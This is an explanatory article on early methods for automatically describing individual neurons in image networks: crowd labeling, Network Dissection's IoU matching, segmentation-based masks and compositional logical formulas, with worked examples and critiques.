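# Automatic neuron description in vision networks before language-model explainers

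## What a neuron description is and why researchers automated it

Automatic neuron description is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. It uses programs to describe individual neurons in words, such as "lamp", "red objects" or "the legs of animals". The first such programs, published between 2017 and 2022, dealt with networks that process images. A description is a claim about when a neuron becomes active, and it can be wrong, vague or true of only part of the neuron's behavior.

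### Neurons and activation maps

An image network turns a grid of pixels into an answer, such as "bedroom" or "school bus", by passing it through a series of layers. In a convolutional network, the type that the early methods mostly addressed, each layer consists of filters, which are small patterns of weights. The network places a filter over one patch of the layer's input, multiplies each input value by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and sets a negative total to zero. Repeating this across the input with the same filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that are high where the input matches the filter's pattern and zero where it does not. In this literature, a neuron, or unit, is a single output channel of a layer, meaning one filter together with its activation map.

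In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) looked for meaningful neurons in a network with the layout of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that researchers used for many of the early experiments. The network's first layer has 96 neurons, each with a map of 55 by 55 numbers. Later layers take the earlier maps as input instead of pixels. The fifth convolutional layer has 256 neurons, each with a 13 by 13 map. The next two layers have 4,096 neurons each and no spatial layout, so each neuron gives one number per image.

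One neuron near the end of the convolutional layers responds to table lamps. On a photograph of a bedroom, the map of such a neuron is close to zero almost everywhere and high in the few cells over the lamp. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, the map shows only roughly where the lamp is, because each cell depends on a wide patch of the image. In theory, a neuron at this depth takes input from a square 195 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues covered small squares of an image one at a time, recorded how much the activation changed, and found that the region that matters in practice is about 72 pixels wide.

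This network was trained on 2.4 million photographs, each labeled with one of 205 kinds of scene, and "lamp" was not among the labels. The neuron is identified only by a number, so any descriptive name has to come from an observer.

### Reading neurons by hand

A person who wants to read a neuron runs a large collection of images through the network, keeps the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, looks for what they share and writes it down. The collection is the probing dataset. The images or image regions that come out on top are the neuron's exemplar set. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, define it formally. If f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i on an image patch x, then

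E_i = {x : f_i(x) > η_i},

that is, every patch that pushes the neuron above a threshold η_i. No one can list that set, since it ranges over all possible patches. In practice Hernandez and colleagues keep the 15 images with the strongest activation and highlight the regions where the neuron exceeds its own 99th percentile.

Zhou and colleagues made this kind of reading systematic. Their probing dataset held about 200,000 photographs, half of scenes and half of single objects. For each neuron, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly and cut away everything outside the region that drove the activation. They wanted judgments from people with no stake in the outcome, so they sent the cutouts to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker had to describe the common theme in their own words, mark the images that did not fit it, and assign the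 theme to one of six groups, ordered from simple to complex: lines and colors, textures, surfaces, object parts, whole objects, and scenes. The researchers also planted three images that clearly did not belong, and workers who failed to reject them could not submit the task.

A neuron's score was the share of the 60 images that fit the theme. Zhou and colleagues called this score precision, a word that later work on scoring descriptions uses for something else. About 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%. Most themes were lines and colors in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. Among the 256 neurons of the last convolutional stage, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people at various scales or in various activities, and 6 detected lamps, each a different type. A network with the same layout, but trained to recognize ImageNet objects, had 15 neurons for dogs.

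The objects that neurons detected were mostly ones useful for recognizing scenes. Across object classes, the number of neurons per class correlated at 0.84 with how often that class was the best clue to the scene, compared with 0.54 for how often the object appeared in the photographs. This is decent evidence that the workers' labels capture something the network uses and are more than an interpretation of 60 pictures.

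In that last stage, however, 115 of the 256 neurons detected no object. Antonio Torralba, one of the researchers, offered several guesses in MIT News' *Object recognition for free* (2015): poor detectors, incomplete training, or "pieces that we don't know how to name". The last possibility would be a problem for any method that describes neurons in words, because a neuron may respond consistently to a visual pattern that English has no word for.

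The human labels, which later work used as a reference, are also somewhat unreliable. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed new raters each label with 15 highlighted images for the neuron. The raters accepted the label for 194 of the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer but for only 57 of the 96 in the first. People seem to agree on objects more readily than on textures and shapes.

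A more basic objection is that a label based on a neuron's top 60 images describes those images and may reveal little about how the neuron responds to others. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, imitated the procedure on AlexNet, using ImageNet's class labels in place of human raters. They found a neuron for which 59 of the top 60 images show Monarch butterflies, which makes it a butterfly detector under the 75% rule. But the images they ran through the network included 1,241 Monarchs, and the neuron's activation on them covered its entire range, including exactly zero on 72 of them. Gale and colleagues also stress that only 5% of the Monarchs made the top 60, but this is weaker evidence than the zeros because a list of 60 has no room for more.

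Researchers can also use an optimizer to generate images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, but a person still has to interpret them. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 generated images per neuron and asked whether the images shared a concrete object or place. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for 4.3% of the neurons in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. For the output layer, where every neuron stands for a named class, the figure was 59.3%. The question excluded colors, shapes and textures, so the other neurons were not necessarily meaningless.

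Some exemplar sets don't fit a single label because they contain two themes. Hernandez and colleagues show a neuron that fires for dog faces and for cupcakes. A neuron that fires for several unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several groups that reported such neurons in vision networks, starting in 2016. These neurons are hard to describe in a task that asks for one theme and a list of the exemplars that don't fit it. If a worker writes "dog faces" and excludes the cupcakes, the neuron is recorded as a dog detector with a low score, even though "dog faces and cupcakes" would have covered nearly all the exemplars.

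### How much work it is

Hernandez and colleagues collected descriptions from three people for each of some 20,000 neurons in seven networks. They reported that each description took about 30 seconds and cost about $0.08. Those rates allow a rough estimate of the time and money needed to describe other networks.

| Network | Neurons | Descriptions, at three each | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
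| AlexNet, five convolutional layers | 1,376 | 4,128 | 34 | $330 |
| ResNet-152, first layer and four later stages | 3,904 | 11,712 | 98 | $940 |
| InceptionV1, whole network | about 10,000 | 30,000 | 250 | $2,400 |

The count for InceptionV1 comes from Distill, an online journal whose contributors set out in 2020 to go through that network together, neuron by neuron. All of the figures are on the low side, because writing one sentence about 15 images takes much less work than sorting 60, and a researcher who wants to understand a neuron properly will spend far more than half a minute on it.

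Even so, labeling a single network by hand is affordable. MIT News' *Peering into neural networks* (2017) described some of the larger networks as "cost-prohibitive" to analyze with crowd workers, which looks overstated at these rates. The better argument for automation is that researchers have to repeat the labeling, because a set of labels applies to only one set of weights. After retraining from a different random start, neuron 13 may have nothing to do with lamps. Bau and colleagues wanted to compare networks trained on different tasks, follow one network through its training, and see what happens to the labels when they mix a layer's neurons together mathematically. Each comparison requires labeling an entire layer again by the same standard, or the counts can't be compared. A program can do this, and the fastest of the early ones, *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), labels five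 layers of the network ResNet-50 in four minutes.

### Four steps that every method shares

Whether a person or a program does the describing, the procedure has the same parts:

1. Choose the images to run through the network.
2. Record the neuron's activation on each image, as a full map or boiled down to one number.
3. Obtain concept information, meaning some source that tells which words apply to which images or regions.
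4. Pick the words that best match the recorded activations.

In Zhou and colleagues' work, software already handled the images and the recording. The crowd worker supplied the knowledge of concepts, such as what a lamp looks like, and did the matching by eye. To automate neuron description, researchers therefore needed another source of that knowledge and a formula for the match.

Researchers found three substitutes. Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, uses photographs in which people had already labeled what each pixel shows. Hernandez and colleagues paid people to describe neurons and used those descriptions to train MILAN to caption neurons. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a model that was trained on pairs of images and captions and can score how well any text fits any image.

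| Method | Source of concept information | Rule for the match | Whose work it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by hand (Zhou and colleagues) | The worker's own knowledge | The worker's judgment | Crowd workers, again for every new neuron |
| Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues) | Pixel labels for about 1,200 concepts | Largest overlap between the area where the neuron fires and the labeled area | Pixel annotators |
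| MILAN (Hernandez and colleagues) | A captioner trained on 60,000 descriptions | The sentence that suits this neuron's images and would not suit just any neuron's | Caption writers who described other neurons |
| CLIP-Dissect (Oikarinen and Weng) | CLIP's scores for every pairing of image and word | The word whose scores best follow the neuron's activations | Authors of web captions |

All of these methods still depend on human work, but people do it once, before anyone opens the network under study, and researchers can reuse it. That earlier work limits the descriptions a method can produce. Bau and colleagues say that a neuron tuned to a concept missing from their labeled images will score badly, however clear the concept might be to a person looking at the exemplar set. A captioner picks up the habits of the people who wrote its training sentences. People writing web captions describe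 what seems worth mentioning about a picture, and that seldom includes details such as many thin parallel lines.

The choice of images and the way activations are recorded vary as much between methods as the source of the words does, but they received less attention. Network Dissection can use only images with its pixel labels, which it compares with whole activation maps. MILAN uses 15 images per neuron. CLIP-Dissect accepts any set of unlabeled images but averages each activation map into a single number, which discards information about where in the image the neuron fired.

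*Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues in May 2023, marks a fairly clear end point for this line of work. They used GPT-4, a large language model, to write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a text network. OpenAI's announcement of the same title gives the familiar reason that inspection by hand "doesn't scale well". At half a minute each, writing one description per neuron by hand would have taken about 2,560 hours. The method still recorded activations, as the earlier vision methods had, but on text instead of images. A general-purpose model now supplied both the knowledge of concepts and the wording, so the method needed no pixel labels, purpose-built captioner or fixed word list. By the time of *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers were applying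 such pipelines to sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a layer's activations found by a second network. Researchers hope that each of these directions stands for one thing.

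## Matching neurons to labeled image regions

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues published in 2017, treats a neuron as a rough outline of one kind of thing in a photograph. It scores how well the neuron outlines each concept in a collection of labeled images, then names the neuron after the highest-scoring concept. The quality of a description therefore depends on the labeled images and on how a match is defined.

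### The labeled images

Bau and colleagues wanted labels for concepts ranging in complexity from colors to whole scenes, but no single image collection had them all. They merged five existing collections into Broden (the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), which has more than 60,000 images and six categories of concept.

| Category | Source of the labels | Images per concept, on average | Concepts |
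|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Computed from the pixels | 59,250 | 11 |
| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Part | Pascal-Part and ADE | 854 | 234 |
| Object | Pascal-Context and ADE | 491 | 584 |
| Scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the same work, gives a total of 1,197 concepts. This is less than the sum of the rows, presumably because some words belong to more than one category.

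Object, part and material labels mark regions of an image, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A program assigned the color labels, giving every pixel one of eleven common color names. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on the left front leg of a cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored position words such as "left", and dropped labels with fewer than ten images.

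### From activation map to score

The program runs every Broden image through the network and stores each neuron's activation map. It doesn't retrain or alter the network. It then has to decide where a neuron "fires", since activations are continuous numbers. For each neuron k it pools the activations from all positions in all images and finds the value T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed:

P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.

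Each neuron has its own threshold, so a neuron with generally large activations has no advantage over one with small activations. Only 0.5% of a neuron's activations exceed its threshold. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, where each map has 169 cells, that is less than one cell per image on average. A neuron that responds to lamps will exceed its threshold in several cells of a photograph with a lamp, and in no cells of most other photographs.

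The activation map is much coarser than the labels, so the program enlarges it to their resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between neighboring cells with a smooth blend of their values. It centers each cell on the image patch that the cell takes input from. The program then sets every position that reaches T_k to 1 and every other position to 0. The resulting mask, M_k(x), marks where neuron k fires in image x.

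For each concept c, the labels supply a second mask, L_c(x), that marks where the concept is present. The score for the pair is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two masks share divided by the area that either covers:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

The bars stand for the number of pixels, and both sums run over the images before the division. This gives one score for the whole dataset instead of an average over images, and an image in which the neuron fires without the concept lowers the score by enlarging the denominator. The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as c. Most Broden images have no texture label, for example, and including them would treat a missing label as a missing texture.

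The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's description, and if the IoU exceeds 0.04, the neuron counts as a detector for that concept. To rate a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts its neurons detect, so ten lamp detectors add one to the count.

CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a faster version of the original code from the same laboratory, takes about 20 minutes for ResNet-18 and two hours for the larger DenseNet-161. Its results differ slightly from the original's because it enlarges the maps differently.

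### A worked example

Suppose the images have 10 million pixels in total. A neuron's masks cover 0.5% of them, or 50,000 pixels, and lamps cover 30,000. If the masks and the lamps overlap on 12,000 pixels, the union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 12,000 = 68,000 and the IoU is about 0.18. The neuron is a good lamp detector by the standards of Network Dissection, even though about three quarters of the area where it fires is not lamp.

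To pass the cut-off of 0.04, the same neuron's masks need to overlap the lamps by only about 3,080 pixels, a tenth of the lamps' area. This is still some twenty times the overlap expected by chance, since masks placed at random would share about 150 pixels with the lamps.

The formula also sets limits that have nothing to do with how well a neuron tracks a concept. The shared area can't exceed the smaller of the two masks, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. It follows that

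IoU ≤ (smaller share of the pixels) / (larger share of the pixels).

When a neuron's masks cover 0.5% of all pixels and the IoU threshold is 0.04, a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of the pixels can never pass. For a concept that covers 20%, the IoU is at most 0.005 / 0.20 = 0.025, even if every pixel of the masks lies on the concept. For a concept that covers 0.01%, the IoU is at most 0.0001 / 0.005 = 0.02, even if the neuron fires on all of it.

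These figures assume that the sums run over all images. In Broden this is true for colors, since every pixel has a color. In the other categories, a neuron may fire on more or less than 0.5% of the relevant pixels, and the limits change in proportion. A neuron that fires on 2% of the area of the texture images could match a texture covering up to half of that area.

Each pixel has one of the eleven color labels, so a color covers 9% of the pixels on average, and one that covers much more than that cannot pass the cut-off. This may be why colors are rare among the results. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, lists the 72 concepts that pass the cut-off in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes: 32 objects, 25 textures, 6 scenes, 6 parts, 2 materials and a single color, red.

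The 0.5% threshold also affects which kind of label a neuron gets. Zhou and colleagues varied it between 0.25% and 4% and found that looser thresholds give more neurons general labels such as colors and textures. For example, a neuron that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses both end up labeled "brown". They conclude that a strict threshold shows what a neuron is specifically sensitive to. That is reasonable, but part of the shift follows from the IoU formula alone. If brown covers 15% of the pixels, the best possible IoU for "brown" is 0.03 when the neuron's masks cover 0.5% and 0.27 when they cover 4%. A neuron that responds to brown things in general could not get that label under the strict setting.

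Rare concepts have the opposite problem. An object that fills 5% of each of ten photographs in a set of 20,000 covers 0.0025% of the pixels, far below the lower limit. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) describes a possible case, a neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The neuron's IoU with "ocean" is 0, although ocean photographs are among the images that activate it most. The concepts with which it has a high IoU include "nursery", "cradle" and "attic", which look rather unlike one another.

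### Do people accept the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the program's labels on an AlexNet trained on scenes, because the 2014 study had already collected human descriptions of its neurons. Three people had each written a short phrase for every neuron. Zhou and colleagues kept the most common phrase or, where the three disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. The comparison included only neurons whose phrase new raters had accepted.

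For each of those neurons, raters saw 15 images with the strongest regions highlighted and voted on whether a word or phrase described most of those regions. Some of these descriptions came from people and some from Network Dissection. They appeared in random order, and the raters didn't know the source of each.

| Layer | Neurons in the comparison | Human labels judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
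|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program's labels come closest to human ones in the last layer, where most neurons respond to objects. For the 114 neurons there that people had described as objects, raters accepted 75% of the program's labels and 90% of the human ones. For the 21 scene neurons, they accepted 86% of the program's labels and 81% of the human ones, a difference of about one neuron. The program did badly on textures. For the 23 neurons in conv5 that people had described by texture, raters accepted 39% of its labels and 96% of the human ones.

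Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to the vocabulary, since Broden's colors and textures match good interpretations for only a minority of those neurons. The limit on common colors may also contribute, because people had described 36 of the 57 neurons by color.

The comparison favors the program more than it appears to. It excludes the neurons that people could not describe, a quarter of conv5, though the program labels those too. The raters also saw only the 15 images that activated each neuron most strongly, so they would accept a label that fits those images but fails everywhere else. Gale and colleagues found the same weakness in interpreting neurons by hand.

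Some mismatches are easy to understand. The program labels one conv4 neuron "crosswalk" where human annotators wrote "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where they wrote "windows". A crosswalk is a set of parallel stripes and a window is often a grid, so both descriptions of each neuron probably fit its top images. But "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines" would lead to different predictions about a striped shirt, and IoU offers little help in choosing between them. Broden does contain textures such as "lined" and "banded", but the program scores textures on the texture images and objects on the object images, so it chooses a label by comparing scores computed on different images.

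A label can also be too narrow. Bau and colleagues note that neuron 759 in one layer of GoogLeNet, one of the network's two best matches for "airplane", fires on white ellipsoids as well as jets.

### Comparing networks

Bau and colleagues applied the same standard to every network, so they could compare which networks contain the most recognizable neurons. They mostly compared the last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common. ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The extended version of the paper adds DenseNet-161, which comes second.

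This ranking partly reflects layer size. The last stage of ResNet-152 has 2,048 neurons and AlexNet's has 256, so ResNet has many more chances to match a concept. VGG-16 has the most unique detectors per neuron. Zhou and colleagues list the effect of size among the possible biases of their method, but they keep the total count of unique detectors because it better reflects how varied a network's concepts are. When they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons, the number of unique detectors rose clearly, but widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons added few more.

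Networks trained to recognize scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on the objects in ImageNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that detecting objects helps a network recognize scenes because a scene consists of several objects. Another possible explanation is Broden's vocabulary, which suits rooms and streets because much of the dataset comes from ADE, a collection of scene photographs. A network trained on ImageNet must distinguish many dog breeds, and a neuron that detects one breed would get a poor score for "dog".

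The group also dissected networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as reassembling a scrambled image, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, or coloring a black-and-white photograph. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none came close to the networks trained on labeled scenes or objects. The network trained to color photographs had almost no color detectors. This is expected, since it receives only gray images, and it is some evidence that the labels aren't arbitrary. In contrast, a network that Zhou and colleagues trained to write captions developed many object detectors.

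Other comparisons varied the training of a single network:

- Starting from different random weights gave similar numbers of detectors.
- Without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training, AlexNet had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.
- Batch normalization, which rescales the activations in each layer during training, reduced the number of detectors considerably, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. A network can thus get better at its task while its neurons become harder to name.
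- Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Two neurons matched "road" before they settled on "car" and "airplane".

When Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer kept their labels. The other 117 changed, including one that went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. The new target resembled the old one in shape for 47 of these neurons, in texture for 31, in color for 18, and in type of object for 13. Only 8 showed no clear resemblance. Many of these neurons seem to respond to a visual pattern that persists through retraining, and the object label seems to name something that has that pattern.

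Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network, but the ranking of the networks by that number stays stable. The absolute numbers are much less informative than the ranking. *Shape or Texture* (2021) compares Network Dissection with another method for estimating how much of a network encodes texture. It finds that the two methods give different numbers of neurons, and lists the activation threshold and the IoU cut-off among the reasons. The comparison covers only texture because Broden contains no shape concepts.

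### Objections and replies

The method can only match neurons to concepts in its fixed vocabulary, a limitation Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Their examples are the corner of a room, which is missing from Broden and hard to name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is too specific. A neuron that fires only on stool legs covers so little of the "chair" regions that it may not count as a detector. They propose a larger vocabulary, which would help with stool legs, but someone has to think of each concept and mark it in many images before the program can find it. *CoSy* (2024), a later work on evaluating such descriptions, makes the same criticism and adds that each neuron gets only one concept, a problem that logical combinations of concepts were meant to address.

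A second complaint is that the IoU scores are low. The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, calls the method "impressive in its story but not in its details". The best examples reach an IoU of about 0.3, and he finds the cut-off of 0.04 surprisingly low and unexplained. The neurons shown on Bau and colleagues' project page score between 0.058 and 0.293, and the highest score belongs to a ResNet neuron for trains.

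He is right that the original work gives no reason for 0.04. But IoU is a strict measure, and its raw values make the matches look worse than they are. Two regions of equal size that share half their pixels have an IoU of only 0.33. With masks restricted to 0.5% of the pixels, a neuron can't exceed 0.25 for a concept that covers 2% of them. As a baseline, Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's neurons with random mixtures of them, and far fewer concepts passed the same cut-off. A neuron just above 0.04 therefore has a real statistical association with its concept, though that probably doesn't justify calling a neuron at 0.05 a "detector".

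Freiesleben also points out that in ResNet, the network with the most unique detectors, only a small fraction of the neurons pass the cut-off, and that they cover about a quarter of Broden's concepts. As many as 37 neurons match "airplane". The unmatched concepts are weak evidence against the method, since a network trained on scenes doesn't obviously need all 1,197 of them, and some are too rare for any neuron to pass the cut-off. The unmatched neurons are a more serious problem. Zhou and colleagues can explain them by missing or overly broad concepts, or by groups of neurons that represent a concept jointly, but the method can't distinguish these cases from a neuron that has no clear meaning.

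Gale and colleagues tested whether neurons in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors could be used to decide if an image contained the object. The neurons had low hit rates and high false-alarm rates. This task differs from outlining a region, but it is close to what most readers will understand by "airplane detector".

### Replacing the hand-made masks

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) kept the IoU score but produced the concept masks with a segmentation network, which is trained to mark the region that each object or material occupies.

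The change began with image generators. Bau explains that a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images, makes pictures that come without labels. A segmentation network can label them as fast as the GAN produces them. In a GAN trained on kitchen photographs, the 2020 work found one layer with 19 neurons that matched objects, such as ovens and chairs, and 41 that matched parts of objects. The method then worked equally well for classifiers.

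| | 2017 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Concept masks | Mostly human labels, in Broden | A segmentation network |
| Images (for classifiers) | Broden | Scene photographs held out from training |
| Concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
| Categories | Scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures, colors | Objects, parts, materials, colors |
| Area where a neuron fires | Top 0.5% | Top 1% |
| IoU cut-off | 0.04 | 0.04 |
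| Share of pixels a concept may cover | 0.02% to 12.5% | 0.04% to 25% |

The larger number of concepts is somewhat misleading. The segmentation network distinguishes 335 kinds of object, compared with 584 in Broden, and the 2020 version has no textures or scenes. Most of the growth comes from the 1,452 parts. To find neurons that respond to one side of an object, the researchers split each object class into top, bottom, left and right halves, which makes 1,340 parts for the 335 objects. However, every image now has a mask for every concept, so all the scores for a neuron come from the same images. The limits on concept size in the last row are exact.

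The new version matched the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16 to 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. The return of colors is at least consistent with the wider limits. The variety of object parts peaked two layers earlier, where neurons matched 25 parts but only 28 objects.

The segmentation network makes many mistakes. Against human labels, its average IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. Since IoU is symmetric, a neuron that traced every object perfectly would score only about 23% on average against these masks, so the low scores of real neurons may partly reflect errors in the masks. Errors can also raise a neuron's score if the neuron responds to the same things that the segmentation network mislabels as airplanes. Generated images add a further risk because the segmentation network can mislabel unrealistic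 ones, and Bau shows two generator neurons that coincide with such images.

To check a label without relying on the masks, Bau and colleagues tested neuron 150, which had an IoU of only 0.09 with "airplane", on ImageNet images that were not used to train the network or label the neuron. Used as a classifier with a simple threshold, the neuron separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on airplanes and on everything else) of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to the named object even when its IoU is low.

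The same result is compatible with the high false-alarm rates that Gale and colleagues found. Airplanes make up 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the neuron's accuracy is 85.6% on both airplane and non-airplane images, then among 100,000 images divided evenly between the classes, it fires on about 171 of the 200 airplanes and about 14,400 other images, so only around 1% of the images that make it fire show an airplane. A higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms but miss more airplanes. "Airplane" is therefore a good guess at what raises this neuron's activation, even though it poorly describes the set of images that make it fire at that threshold.

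A researcher can now use any collection of photographs, or a generator's output, without anyone having to label it. People still had to label the training data for the segmentation network, which came from ADE20K, the same scene collection that supplied much of Broden. Adding a concept still requires people to mark it in many images and retrain the network. Someone also has to check a sample of the results, because errors in the masks lead to errors in the descriptions without any warning.

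Segmentation models that accept free-form words reduce the dependence on a fixed list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses such models to describe neurons with combinations of concepts. In one of its comparisons, the average IoU rises from 0.193 with a closed vocabulary to 0.269 with the better of two open ones, while detection accuracy changes little, from 0.385 to 0.369.

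## Descriptions that combine several concepts

Network Dissection labels each neuron with a single concept, which is a poor fit for a neuron that fires for several things, or for one thing only in certain surroundings. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, give an example from a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The best single match for neuron 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the neuron responds to most kinds of sports field except football fields. Mu and Andreas therefore describe neurons with logical formulas that combine concepts. They otherwise follow Network Dissection, using the same Broden labels, 0.5% threshold and IoU score.

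### Building a formula

Every concept in Broden is a mask over pixels, so the logical operators work pixel by pixel. OR marks pixels with either label, AND marks pixels with both, and NOT marks pixels without the label. OR suits a neuron that fires for several things, while AND NOT excludes exceptions. AND can restrict a thing to a setting, because a scene label covers the whole image. For example, "bed AND bedroom" marks only beds in bedrooms.

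For neuron 483, a search over such formulas returned "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The following example uses invented areas to show how a formula like this comes about. Suppose again that the neuron's masks cover 50,000 of 10 million pixels. Water covers 200,000 pixels, and the neuron fires on 30,000 of them. Rivers cover another 40,000, and the neuron fires on 12,000 of those. Half of these 240,000 pixels are blue, but the neuron fires on only 2,000 of the blue ones.

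| Formula | Area of the formula | Shared with the neuron | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 200,000 | 30,000 | 220,000 | 0.14 |
| water OR river | 240,000 | 42,000 | 248,000 | 0.17 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 120,000 | 40,000 | 130,000 | 0.31 |

Excluding blue helps most, because it halves the formula's area and loses only 2,000 shared pixels.

There are about 12 billion ways to join up to three of the 1,105 concepts, too many to score, so Mu and Andreas use a beam search. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept and operator, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length. Each round of extension requires scoring only about 33,000 formulas.

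For the 512 neurons in the network's last convolutional layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with up to ten, and allowing more than ten added little. The IoU of neuron 106 rose from 0.05 to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. Its longest formula joins eight sports venues and excludes football fields and railings.

Mu and Andreas then read the ten-concept formulas of 128 random neurons and looked at the images. They judged 40 neurons (31%) polysemantic and 88 meaningful. For 50 of the 88, the formula combines related concepts, such as different kinds of tower. Another 10 detect a narrower version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue. The remaining 28 respond to a visual pattern that the words don't name. One of them has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These things share vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. A reader with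 only the formula would probably call this neuron polysemantic.

Longer formulas also make the descriptions more distinct. With single concepts, 15 neurons share the label "pool table", and only 42% of labels belong to just one neuron. That share rises to 97% with three concepts. Mu and Andreas see this as a sign that neurons are specialized, but it's weak evidence, because even neurons that differ only slightly will rarely get the same formula when billions of formulas are possible.

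### Predicting the network's mistakes

A formula also implies how the neuron will respond to new images, and Mu and Andreas used this to fool the network. The neurons they studied feed almost directly into the output, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how much the neuron contributes to that class. They looked for neurons whose formula included something irrelevant to the class, then edited a photograph by hand to match the formula.

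The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas colored the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks trained on the same scenes. A neuron that contributes to the class "clean room" also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though not consistently in the other networks. This edit worked at most sizes and positions, as long as the igloo wasn't too small. A similar edit meant to turn a street into a fire escape was less reliable.

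These edits are better evidence than a higher IoU, because the search did not use the edited pictures. But Mu and Andreas picked the examples, and a pasted igloo affects many neurons at once. A stricter test would set the neuron's output to zero and check whether the igloo still changes the prediction. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

A network isn't necessarily more accurate on inputs that activate its well-described neurons. In the scene network, a neuron's IoU with its description correlated at 0.31 with the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate that neuron. In a text network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. The neurons that were easiest to describe in the text network tracked superficial cues, such as the word "nobody".

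### Formulas from image labels

Mu and Andreas's formulas, which they call compositional explanations, still need an outline of every concept in every image. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues introduced INVERT, a method that needs only labels for whole images. For ImageNet networks, they used the 1,000 class labels plus 473 broader categories, such as "truck", from the dictionary WordNet.

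INVERT averages each activation map into one number and runs a beam search for the formula with the highest AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a random image that fits the formula activates the neuron more strongly than one that doesn't. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Because the AUC uses the ranking of all the images, INVERT doesn't need a threshold for when the neuron fires.

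AUC ignores how rare a concept is, and the best-scoring description is typically one narrow class. Bykov and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. For neuron 88 of a ResNet-18, broader formulas have a lower AUC:

| Formula | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| recreational vehicle OR truck AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
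| public transport OR motor vehicle AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

Even an AUC of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because the three classes in the first formula have only 150 of the 50,000 images in the probing dataset. At that AUC, an image from these classes ranks, on average, below about 2,000 images from other classes.

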